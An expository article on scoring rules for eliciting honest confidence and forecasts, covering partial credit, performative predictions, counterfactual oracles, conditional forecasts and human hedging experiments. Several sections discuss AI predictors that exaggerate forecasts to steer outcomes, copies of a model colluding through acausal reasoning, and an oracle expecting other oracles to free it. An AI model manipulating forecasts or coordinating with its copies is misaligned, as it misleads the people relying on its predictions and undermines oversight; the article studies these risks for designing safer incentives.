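When the grader gives partial credit, rewarding a person's confidence report can lead them to choose a worse answer. Suppose the correct answer is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the grader gives a mark of 1 for the exact number and 0.5 for missing by one. A person gives the numbers probabilities of 0.40, 0, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.10. Answering 3 has the highest expected mark, 0.405, but answering 1 has an expected mark of 0.400 and is more likely to be exactly right. If the lottery for reporting confidence in "my answer is exactly right" has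 a prize worth one mark, the expected total is 0.98 for answering 1 and 0.95 for answering 3, so the person switches to 1, the worse answer. Pęski and Stewart show that no other payment scheme avoids this distortion for a task of this kind.

The grader can instead ask, "What mark do you expect?" If u is the mark and r is the report, a payment of 2ur − r² makes the honest expectation the best report, and the expected payment is then the square of the expected mark. The person still does best to answer 3. For experimenters who want a measure of confidence, Pęski and Stewart suggest asking how far the person expects their choice to fall short of the best possible one. The best possible payoff depends only on the truth, so this "expected regret" question is aligned in every task.

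Pęski and Stewart doubt that an experimenter who has people make repeated choices can avoid these problems by keeping the second question secret until the person has answered the first. This approach is even less promising for training, where a model may see the same format thousands of times.

### Questions about a whole test

Pęski and Stewart's results are more surprising when a test has several questions and pays for each correct answer. The experimenter can ask people for their expected score, because that is proportional to their expected earnings, but can't ask how likely they are to score above a cutoff.

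Their simplest example is a test that asks the same question four times, with four possible answers. Suppose the favourite answer has a 0.4 chance of being right. Repeating it gives an expected average score of 0.4 and a 0.4 chance of getting at least one question right. Giving a different answer each time lowers the average score to 0.25 but guarantees exactly one correct answer. If the average score and the lottery prize carry equal weight, and the experimenter asks about the chance of at least one correct answer, repeating is worth 0.40 from the average score plus 0.58 from the lottery, or 0.98. Varying the answers is worth 0.25 plus 1, or 1.25. Varying them is better unless the favourite has at least a 58% chance of being right.

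Making the lottery prize smaller would fix this case, but not every case. A test of two yes-or-no questions is enough to show why. The experimenter asks for the chance of getting at least one right, and the person may hold either of these beliefs:

| Correct answers | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| yes, no | 0 | 0.20 |
| no, yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| no, no | 0.25 | 0.25 |

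Under both beliefs, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right on the first question, and "yes" is the better answer to the second. So "yes, yes" and "no, yes" tie for the best expected score. Wherever they tie, the total payment must be equal too. Otherwise, a person close to indifference would pick the answer that is slightly worse for the test.

As the belief moves gradually from A to B, the chance of at least one correct answer after "yes, yes" stays at 0.75, so the best report stays the same and the expected payment changes along a straight line. After "no, yes", the chance falls from 1 to 0.8, so the honest report changes too. In Savage's picture, if each new honest report is strictly best, the expected payment follows a curve. A curve can't match a straight line all the way from A to B, so somewhere between them the payment breaks the tie and distorts the choice. Pęski and Stewart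 prove that every cutoff, including full marks, has this problem on tests of three or more multiple-choice questions.

The question "how much did your score improve from the first part to the second?" is incentivizable, even though failing the first part on purpose would increase the improvement. Pęski and Stewart's January 2025 draft, *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, gives an explicit payment of the number of correct answers plus rX − r²/2, where X is the improvement in the average score and r is the forecast of X.

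With five questions in each part, a correct answer is worth 1 − r/5 points in the first part and 1 + r/5 points in the second. Since r lies between −1 and 1, every correct answer is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 points, so the person always does best to try. But this only holds if the forecast is worth few enough points. If the experimenter multiplied the points for the forecast by ten, someone who forecast an improvement of 0.6 would lose 0.2 points for each correct answer in the first part.

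Improvement, unlike a cutoff, is a weighted sum of the scores on the separate questions. Pęski and Stewart show that, under mild conditions, a question about a test is incentivizable exactly when it is aligned with some weighted sum of this kind, where the weights can be negative. A cutoff depends on how the outcomes are correlated, which does not affect the expected total score. A question about a cutoff gives the person the same reason to spread or concentrate answers as a prize for passing a threshold would.

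### Asking about every possible choice

All of these results assume that the experimenter asks for one number. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, show that any question becomes incentivizable if the experimenter can ask several. Their counterfactual scoring rule asks for a forecast under every action that the person could have chosen. With possible actions a₁ to aₘ, forecasts r₁ to rₘ and a question Y, the payment is

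u(a; θ) − Σⱼ [Y(aⱼ; θ) − rⱼ]².

The chosen action a appears only in the first term. Every forecast counts no matter which action the person takes, so the choice can't make the forecasts easier to get right.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, in which people choose between a piece rate and a tournament. Suppose the piece rate pays $5 on average, and the tournament pays $20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The experimenter asks for the chance of earning at least $5, which is 0.6 under the piece rate and 0.2 in the tournament. A perfect forecast earns the full payment, and the payment falls in proportion to the Brier loss.

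| Expected payment | Piece rate | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| From the task | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| From one forecast, worth up to $20, about the chosen scheme | $15.20 | $16.80 |
| Total with one forecast | $20.20 | $20.80 |
| From two forecasts, worth up to $10 each, about both schemes | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Total with two forecasts | $21.00 | $20.00 |

With one forecast, the person enters the tournament because losing is easier to predict. With two, the forecasts earn $16 whichever option the person chooses, so the person chooses the piece rate. The task payment can be any amount above zero, whereas under the k = 1 reward the payment for a correct solution has to be at least as large as the weight on confidence.

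To score the second forecast, the experimenter has to know what would have happened under the scheme the person didn't choose. This is easy if people would solve the same number of problems under either scheme. If competition makes them work harder or panic, the experimenter can't see the outcome needed for the score.

The larger problem is the number of forecasts. Someone who answers ten multiple-choice questions with four options each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, and the rule requires a forecast for each. Chen, Wang and Zhang offer three ways to reduce this number. One is to ask for the probability of each possible truth, which helps if there are fewer possible truths than actions. Another is to group the actions and ask one question per group, accepting some distortion within groups.

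The third method looks for forecasts from which the rest can be calculated. Suppose a person estimates a quantity θ and the experimenter wants to know the squared error that the person expects. For an estimate a, the squared error is a² − 2aθ + θ², so the experimenter can calculate its expected value for every possible estimate from two forecasts, the expected values of θ and θ², instead of asking for thousands. The method barely reduces the number of forecasts needed for the chance of full marks on the ten-question test, because each set of answers is correct in a different case and needs its own probability.

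When a language model writes free text, there is no complete list of possible solutions. The grader could fix a short list of candidate solutions in advance and score the model's confidence in each, whatever solution the model submits. This is safe because the list doesn't depend on the model's choice, but it reveals the model's confidence in its own solution only if that solution is on the list.

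## Answers that change the outcomes of other questions

When people read an answer and act on it, the answer can change events. This breaks condition 4, which requires that no answer affect a scored outcome. Such a prediction is called performative. It can change the event it is about, as when a forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers onto other roads, or the outcome of a different question.

### One answer and its own outcome

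*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this influence with a function f. If the forecaster publishes the probability p, the event has probability f(p). A fixed point is a value of p for which f(p) = p, so the forecast is accurate once people have reacted to it. The paper counts a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, because readers can rely on such a forecast.

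In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three are honest, though the bank would much prefer the first. The expected Brier loss from publishing p is

(p − f(p))² + f(p) · (1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster normally can't change the second term, but here it can. The expected loss is 0.09 at the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6. The best report is 1, which isn't a fixed point. Reporting 1 raises the chance of a run to 0.946 and cuts the expected loss to 0.054.

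Weaker influence also distorts the answer. Suppose an event's chance moves a fifth of the way from 0.8 towards whatever the forecaster publishes, so 0.8 is the only report that matches the resulting chance. A slight exaggeration barely raises the first term of the expected loss, the squared gap between the report and the chance, but it lowers the second term, the variance of the outcome, in proportion to the exaggeration. The best report is 0.9, which makes the chance 0.82 and reduces the expected loss from 0.16 to 0.154.

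Whenever the best report under the Brier score lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the rate at which the chance changes with the report. The gap is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or equals one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth strictly proper rules. If nature draws f at random from a suitably varied family of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point between the extremes is zero.

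They also show that if the chance never moves by more than α times the change in the report, the best report under the Brier score misses the resulting chance by at most α/2. An α of 0.2 therefore allows an error of up to ten percentage points. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the reported and resulting distributions was 0.10, and the average distance from the fixed point was 0.15.

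For a yes-or-no question, the grader can reduce the error by choosing a different scoring rule. In Savage's construction, where a convex curve G gives the expected score of an honest answer, the error is f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p). With the exponential curve G(p) = exp(20p), an influence f′(p) of 0.2 causes an error of only one percentage point. But the penalty for a given misreport is about 22,000 times as large at a probability of 0.75 as at 0.25, so a model trained with this rule might learn very little about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a limit on the error has stakes that grow exponentially as that limit shrinks.

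With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because the forecaster can misstate a probability where the stakes are low to change another where the stakes are high.

### Two answers

The same thing can happen with two separate yes-or-no questions. Question A asks whether a storm will hit a town tomorrow, which has a chance of 0.3 regardless of what anyone forecasts. Question B asks whether the town's schools will close. If the published answer to A is below 0.5, the schools are equally likely to close or stay open. An answer of 0.5 or more triggers the town's emergency plan, which raises the chance of closure to 0.98. The forecaster knows all this and answers B accurately.

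| Published answer to A | Expected loss on A | Chance of B | Expected loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is proper for each question, but the sum rewards the false answer to A. The lie worsens the expected score on A by 0.04 and improves it on B by 0.23. The log score has the same problem, with an expected total loss of 1.30 for honesty and 0.79 for the lie. Scoring only one randomly chosen question doesn't help either, because it halves both expected totals. The grader could make honesty the best strategy by giving A about six times the weight of B, but only if it knew about the emergency plan.

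When the influence is gradual, the best answer to A under the Brier score satisfies

q_A − p_A = Σⱼ βⱼ · (qⱼ − ½),

where p_A is the true chance of A, qⱼ is the accurate answer to another question j, and βⱼ is the rate at which that question's chance rises with the answer to A. Suppose A again has a chance of 0.3, and B has a chance of 0.8 that rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the answer to A. The best answer to A is then 0.36. With ten questions like B, it is 1. Each extra question that responds to A adds to the reward for misreporting A, while the cost of the lie stays the same.

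The exponential rule makes this worse. If both questions use the curve exp(20p) and there is only one question B, the best answer to A is about 0.70. The stakes are much higher near 0.8, where B lies, than near 0.3, so the forecaster gives up accuracy on A to make B slightly more likely.

*Accuracy and the Imps* responds to a similar case in philosophy, from Hilary Greaves. Emily can see a child in front of her, while ten others who can read her mind wait in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others comes out with probability one half. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, they all come out. The first belief gives a total expected Brier loss of 2.5 over the eleven propositions, while the second gives a loss of 1. Most people would call the second belief irrational, so the example challenges the view that rational beliefs are those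 that minimise expected inaccuracy.

Linked markets can create a related incentive, where a trader's first answer changes another person's answer instead of the event. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe work by Dimitrov and Sami on two prediction markets for different but related events. A trader may misreport in one market to mislead a trader in the other, then profit by correcting the second trader's mistake.

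### Rewarding each answer only with its own score

The simplest remedy is to reward the answer to A only with the score on A. In the storm example, the honest answer then has an expected loss of 0.21 and the lie has an expected loss of 0.25, so the forecaster has no reason to lie. The grader can still reward the answer to B with the score on B.

This doesn't stop A from influencing its own outcome. Forecasting a fuel shortage, unlike forecasting a storm, makes one more likely, because drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks. If the chance of a shortage starts at 0.3 and moves a fifth of the way towards the published forecast, the report with the best expected score is 0.23, even when the grader scores no other question.

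*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that fines misreporting. In the fuel example, an expected fine of five times the squared misreport raises the best report from 0.23 to 0.293. With any strictly proper score, no finite fine makes the honest report exactly optimal unless the chance is 0, 0.5 or 1. A fixed fee combined with an audit would work, but Chan acknowledges that this form of audit assumes some knowledge of the true probability.

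Ordinary retraining avoids both problems if it treats past outcomes as fixed. Each round fits the new answers to the outcomes that followed the old ones, and the update doesn't reward the model for changing those outcomes. In the fuel example, a forecast that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.34, then 0.308, and settles at 0.3. In the storm example, the answers settle at the honest pair, 0.3 and 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

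However, the fixed point that retraining reaches doesn't depend on how good it is for anyone. In the bank example, a series of forecasts that starts at 0.5 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 climbs to 0.9. Sometimes there is no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients with a predicted mortality above 70%. For one type of patient, mortality is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% leads to 20% mortality, and a forecast of 20% leads to 90%, so retraining never reaches a stable forecast. A forecaster that maximises its expected score reports exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.13.

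A developer who rewards each question separately can still reward the total later, when choosing which model to keep. Hudson notes that population-based training, which keeps the best-performing of several models, and economic competition can both select for this kind of influence. Suppose a developer trains ten models with separate rewards and keeps the one with the best total on live questions. If one model happens to exaggerate storms, its expected loss per pair of questions is 0.27, compared with 0.46 for an honest model, so the developer keeps it.

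### Scoring answers that nobody reads

An answer can't influence people who never see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact in a design for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, the operators withhold the oracle's answers, and an automatic system scores them once the outcomes are known. If the operators do read the answers, the oracle earns nothing. For m questions, the reward is

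R = I · [S(q₁, x₁) + … + S(qₘ, xₘ)],

where I is 1 if the operators withhold the answers and 0 otherwise. Only the withheld cases count, so the best answers are the probabilities that hold if nobody reads them. This is called a counterfactual oracle. In the storm example, B then has a chance of 0.5 whatever the oracle says about A. The expected loss in a withheld case is 0.46 for honesty and 0.50 for the lie.

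The operators must withhold all the answers in the set together. If they withhold each answer separately 1% of the time, they will usually have published A when they score B. The lie's expected loss then returns to about 0.27.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because a company then earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were withheld, but not when they were published. For a company that would earn 6 without a published prediction, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if that prediction is published. If the published prediction were 10.5, the company would earn exactly 10.5.

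Whether this is a flaw depends on how people use the answer. Someone who wants a warning about a disaster needs to know what will happen if nobody acts, so the prediction is useful even if the warning makes it false. But someone who wants to know the company's actual profit gets the wrong number. Withholding answers also reduces the training signal, because if it happens 1% of the time, only that 1% of answer sets provides any.

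The design also depends on what people do when an answer is withheld. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the design, a reader proposed that the oracle assume operators will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that this describes a world with a long run of withheld answers and very frustrated users. If each answer has a 1% chance of being withheld, the chance of three in a row is one in a million.

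Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, extend this objection to two companies, each with its own counterfactual oracle. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. If both predict the price of semiconductors, their predictions settle only when they agree on a fixed point, which the design was meant to avoid. Preventing this would require a world in which no oracle's answers have any influence, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train for that.

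*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are withheld only inside the system's planning model of the world. The operators can then read every real answer, but the predictions are only as accurate as that model.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

The grader can also ask what will happen under each possible response. For the hospital, the two conditional forecasts are 90% mortality without extra care and 20% with it, and both stay correct whatever the hospital decides. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) identify when this works in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If the grader knows only which variables can affect which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the response blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. This condition would fail if a grim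 forecast also made nurses less attentive, because the forecast could then change the patient's chances with or without extra care.

Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not score best. The hospital can observe the outcome only for the treatment it gives. Honest forecasts lead it to choose extra care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that mortality with extra care is 95%, the hospital gives ordinary care, so the false claim is never tested. The forecast of 90% mortality with ordinary care is scored instead. It is accurate, and its expected loss is only 0.09 because outcomes under ordinary care are easier to predict.

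Asking for conditional forecasts does not remove the incentive in the storm example. The forecaster can correctly say that schools close with probability 0.98 under the emergency plan and 0.5 without it. But the answer to A still determines which forecast is scored, and the first has a much lower expected loss.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this failure is general. Unless a scoring rule treats all events as equally easy to predict, there is some way of turning forecasts into actions for which the best-scoring forecast is false, even about the action that follows. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 0.5 chance under one action and a 0.25 chance under another. Correct forecasts lead to the first action and an expected loss of 0.25, while reporting 0.4 for both leads to the second and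 an expected loss of 0.21.

Several methods avoid the problem by assuming more about the decision or by using more data. One is to choose the action partly at random. Chen and Kash characterise the proper scoring rules for every such decision rule. In the simplest version, the grader divides the score by the probability of the action taken, so each forecast has the same weight on average and the conditional forecasts work like ordinary separate questions. The hospital would have to give some patients the treatment that looks worse, and if it did so 5% of the time, it would multiply those scores by 20. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking very bad actions, even rarely, and that very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data.

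Another approach is to pay the forecaster for good results. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that every rule that reliably rewards the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the decision maker's success. Suppose the hospital offers shares that pay 1 if the patient survives, at prices rising steadily from 0 to 1. A forecaster who expects a survival rate of r buys every share priced below r. The profit is rx − r²/2, where x is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Doubling this gives 2rx − r², the same formula as the safe reward for a correct solution with a stated confidence. Under both, the forecaster gains from a better result as well as from an accurate forecast.

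Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, beyond the recommendation itself, such rules can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action. For example, a rule that strictly rewarded honesty about the chance of a particular side effect would make actions with predictable side effects more attractive to recommend.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that any two actions differ in expected value by more than a known amount Δ. The grader gives a reward equal to the value achieved plus Δ times a proper score between 0 and 1. The added term is too small to make up for choosing a worse action, but it still rewards accuracy about the chosen action. In the hospital example, the two survival rates differ by 0.7, so Δ can be 0.5.

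| Payment to the forecaster | Honest forecasts | False claim of 95% mortality with extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the chosen treatment | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Same, with a 5% random switch and reweighting | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| Shares in survival, 2rx − r² | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Survival plus half of (1 − Brier loss) | 1.22 | 0.56 |

The last two payments require the hospital to put its aims into numbers. Survival is easy to count, but many decisions involve goals that are much harder to specify. Hudson adds that basing the reward on the decision maker's satisfaction can fail if the outcome changes what that person wants or can report.

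Boeken and colleagues' other solution removes the reward for predictability. The grader observes n similar cases under the same forecast q, finds that a share s of them resolved yes, and charges

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this charge equals the squared gap between q and the true chance, even when n is only 2. In the storm example, honesty has an expected charge of 0 and the lie 0.04, because making B easier to predict no longer lowers the expected charge. The method needs repeated cases, such as many towns with the same forecasts and emergency plan, but most questions about news events concern something that happens only once. In the hospital example, honesty and the false 95% both have an expected charge of 0, so the method gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either. It penalizes the lie about the storm because the storm's outcome can always be observed, whereas the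 hospital never observes the outcome of the treatment it rejects.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson removes the reward for predictability without needing repeated cases or a numerical measure of success. Two forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If the decision makes the outcome easier to predict, both scores improve equally and the difference doesn't change. Neither forecaster can change the other's score for a given action, so each one's best forecast for that action is its honest one.

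The hospital also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, the hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment, so a single forecaster can't dissuade it from giving extra care. If both claim 95% mortality with extra care, either can gain by telling the truth, because the hospital then chooses extra care and the honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.16, compared with 0.72 for the liar. Hudson proves that the decision maker takes its preferred action in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can guarantee that result for all preferences the decision maker might have.

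The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If the rival instead knows nothing and always answers 0.5, its Brier loss is 0.25 under either treatment, so subtracting its score does not affect which treatment the other forecaster prefers. If the hospital averages the two forecasts, the better-informed forecaster can again gain by steering the hospital towards the more predictable treatment.

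The storm example shows another way that unequal information matters. If both forecasters give conditional forecasts for the schools, the first forecaster finishes 0.04 behind an honest rival by exaggerating the storm. But if each must give a single number for B before the town publishes the first forecaster's answer to A, an honest rival expects the town to publish 0.3 and answers 0.5 for B. The first forecaster answers 0.5 for A and 0.98 for B and finishes 0.19 ahead, so zero-sum scoring would reward the manipulation.

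Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions with high predicted value. The training deliberately let the model benefit from influencing that choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the model became most accurate about the chosen action, but its average accuracy over all actions rose early and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results also stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker did better.

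In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training with two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than removing the incentive did. Hudson suggests that the small differences reward the more accurate forecast for getting its action chosen. These experiments show that the method can work when the incentive is explicit and the forecasts come from copies of one model, but they don't test forecasters with very different knowledge.

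### Whether a predictor would care about other questions

All of these incentives depend on the predictor's objective. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor myopic if it chooses each answer only to optimise that answer's score. A non-myopic predictor also takes its other answers into account, including future ones. Its objective might be to maximise total accuracy, which favours a rapid stream of easy questions, or to minimise total error, which favours being asked as few questions as possible. Even a counterfactual oracle could distort its answers if its objective depended on which questions came next.

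One reader of their essay thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default and wondered why the discussion treated this as uncertain. One argument for this view is that working out how an answer affects other questions takes extra computation, which doesn't improve the training score if the questions don't affect one another. Rubi and Johannes make a similar argument for honesty, which is simpler than calculating which report would maximise a score.

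They think myopia is more likely than not, but reply that nothing in such training pushes towards it. Myopic and non-myopic predictors would give the same answers and earn the same scores, so the developer couldn't tell them apart. Another reader argued that common training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, can easily make a model non-myopic.

The reply holds for questions drawn from past news, since a model's answer can't change an outcome that has already happened. It is weaker when answers in training affect one another. If the training includes cases like the storm example and rewards each answer separately, exaggerating the storm worsens the model's score by 0.04 each time, so training discourages it, whereas rewarding the sum would encourage it. Developers could therefore train against exaggeration directly, though a model might learn to avoid it only in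 situations that resemble the training cases.

The dispute about copies is different because it arises even for a predictor whose only objective is its own score. Suppose two copies of a model are used in neighbouring towns. Each forecasts the storm and school closures in its own town, but each town's emergency plan responds to the storm forecast for the other town. The table shows the first copy's expected loss.

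| | Second copy honest about its storm | Second copy says 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First copy honest about its storm | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| First copy says 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the second copy does, the first does better by being honest, but both do better if both lie than if both are honest. A predictor that considers only the effects of its own answer will be honest. One that assumes its copy will decide as it does compares 0.46 with 0.27 and lies. Rubi and Johannes call these predictors causal and acausal, and argue that acausal reasoning can undo the benefits of myopia. They hope that training will produce causal predictors, but note that a capable acausal one could behave the same way until it met a case where the difference mattered.

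A reader of *Oracle paper* raised the same worry about Armstrong's design. An oracle might treat its own manipulative answer as evidence that earlier oracles had answered the same way, and therefore that one of them would soon set it free. Another reader asked whether the design simply assumes that the AI will "play nice". Armstrong replied that the developers choose the reward and can limit it to a single episode. Their choice determines what the reward covers, but not whether the trained model pursues exactly that reward or how it reasons about its copies.

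When both forecasters are copies of one model, Hudson's method also depends on whether each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. If it does, honesty gives it the best expected score. If it instead assumes that the other will always give the same forecast as it does, the difference between their scores is zero whatever it forecasts, so it has no reason to be honest.

Training each copy on its own score favours the causal answer, even when the copies share all their parameters. If the copies sample their answers independently, a lie raises the lying copy's expected loss by 0.04 and benefits only the other copy, so training makes the lie less likely. If the developer instead rewards both copies with their combined score, the 0.23 reduction in the other copy's expected loss outweighs the 0.04 increase, so training makes the lie more likely.

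## Experiments with paid human subjects

Experimental economists often pay volunteers both for playing a game and for predicting what the other players will do. A risk-averse player can then use the prediction to insure against a bad result in the game. Several experiments have tested whether people do this and whether the theoretical remedies work.

### A hidden hedge and an obvious one

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, ran nine treatments with 282 students in London and Copenhagen. In their main comparisons, one group earned the sum of the payoffs from a game and a prediction. Another group earned only one of the two payoffs, chosen by a fair draw, at twice the exchange rate. In theory, the draw removes the reason to hedge.

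The London students played a prisoner's dilemma in two steps. The first mover can end the game, which gives both players 10 units, or cooperate. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover either cooperates too, which gives each player 14, or takes 17 and leaves the first mover with 7. Participants sat in sessions of ten. Each made a choice as second mover, guessed how many of the other nine had cooperated in that role, and then made a choice as first mover. A guess of g earned

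15 · [1 − ((t − g)/9)²],

where t was the true number.

Cooperating as first mover pays badly if few second movers cooperate, so a hedger would cooperate and then guess that few second movers would. There was no sign of such hedging. Sixteen of the 30 people paid for both tasks cooperated as first mover, as did 17 of the 30 paid for only one, and the cooperators' average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18 respectively. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody mentioned hedging between the tasks, although eight of the 30 people paid for both said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce the risk in the guessing task itself.

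The hedge was hard to spot and weak. Lowering a guess from six to four loses 0.7 units if six others cooperate and gains 2.3 units if only two do, while the first mover's payoff from cooperating varies by 7 units. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (2008), describes a similar task that presented the choice as an investment in stocks. Of the 25 people who invested, two made the low guess that would have insured them, and four guessed too high by the same amount.

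The Copenhagen students played a game with a much more obvious hedge. Two players each choose X or Y, and both earn nothing if they choose the same letter. If they differ, the one who chose X earns 16 and the one who chose Y earns 14. Each player also guesses the other's choice and says how confident they are. A guess made with maximum confidence earns 15 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. This payment rule isn't proper, but Blanco and colleagues wanted extreme guesses because they make hedging easier to detect.

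| Choice and confident guess | Total if the partner chooses X | Total if the partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X, guess Y | 0 | 31 |
| Choose Y, guess X | 29 | 0 |
| Choose X, guess X | 15 | 16 |

The last row is the hedge. A player who thinks the partner has a 60% chance of choosing X expects 17.4 units from choosing Y and guessing X, and 15.4 from the hedge, which is almost free of risk.

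When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 people (33%) chose the same letter twice with full confidence. When one task paid at random, 12 of 74 (16%) did. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.058 and 0.048 on two tests), with a rough 95% interval from about zero to 33 percentage points. The questionnaires are more convincing. Fifteen of the 40 explained how the hedge worked, compared with two of the 74. Eleven of the 13 apparent hedgers gave this explanation when both tasks paid, and none of the 12 did when one task paid at random.

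Some people understood the hedge but didn't use it. A few said they preferred the gamble. Others thought the hedge was so obvious that most partners would choose X, so they chose Y and guessed X to earn 29. Paying for both tasks therefore changed the answers even of people who didn't hedge. In this game, hedgers move towards X and people who anticipate them move towards Y, so a researcher who looked only at how many people chose X could miss both effects.

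Random payment didn't eliminate hedge-like answers either. Many of these came from confusion or arbitrary choices, but four people explained that they wanted to be right in exactly one task, which guaranteed them a 50% chance of being paid whatever their partner did. Someone who trusts their own estimate does better by relying on it in both tasks, but the guarantee may appeal to someone with little confidence in any estimate. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. The result fits Calford and Chakraborty's later finding that random payment can itself change people's choices.

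Small changes to the available options also affected people's choices. When Blanco and colleagues asked only for a letter, without a degree of confidence, the two payment schemes produced almost the same choices. When they added a safe guess to a version that paid for both tasks, hedging nearly disappeared. Many people took the safe guess, even though standard models of risk aversion predict they would prefer the hedge. They may have stopped looking for other ways to reduce their risk once they found an easy one.

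### Larger payments, outside stakes and bets

Armantier and Treich used dice, so they knew the correct probability for every question. They recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where a favourable exchange rate let them offer large payments. For each of 30 events based on rolling two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%, participants chose from a table of payments based on the Brier score. The experimenters drew one event at random and paid only for that one, so participants had no reason to hedge one prediction against another. The treatments instead added a bonus if the event happened, or a chance to bet on it.

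The largest possible score payment in the control group was 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. In the treatment with tenfold payments, it was 40,000 francs, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. The last two columns below come from the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to answers about the simplest events.

| Treatment | People | Prediction | Fitted answer, 15% event | Fitted answer, 80% event |
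|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 43 | Pulled towards 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Payments ten times as large | 43 | Same as control | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Imaginary large payments, fixed fee | 48 | Same as control | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 41 | Lower than control | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 44 | Lower still | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Bet up to 2,000 francs, returning double | 41 | 0.50 for anyone who bets part of the money | 0.30 | 0.69 |
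| Bet up to 2,000 francs, returning four times | 41 | 0.25 for anyone who bets part of the money | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Payment size had the clearest effect, with tenfold payments pulling answers much closer to one half. Armantier and Treich had predicted no change, on the common assumption that relative risk aversion is constant, so the result suggests that this aversion rises with income. Imaginary payments gave the least biased answers, but also noisier ones. On the ten simplest events, people offered imaginary payments put neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the control group.

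The bonuses lowered answers about likely events, as predicted, but had no clear effect on answers about unlikely ones. The theory predicted that people would understate every probability with the larger bonus, but the fitted curve shows that they still overstated probabilities below about 39%.

The bets also had a weaker effect than predicted. People who bet more on an event tended to distort their prediction of it more, which suggests they were using the score as insurance. But their answers still rose with the true probability, whereas the theory predicted that everyone who bet part of the money would give the same answer. On average, participants also bet something on very unlikely events and kept some money back on very likely ones.

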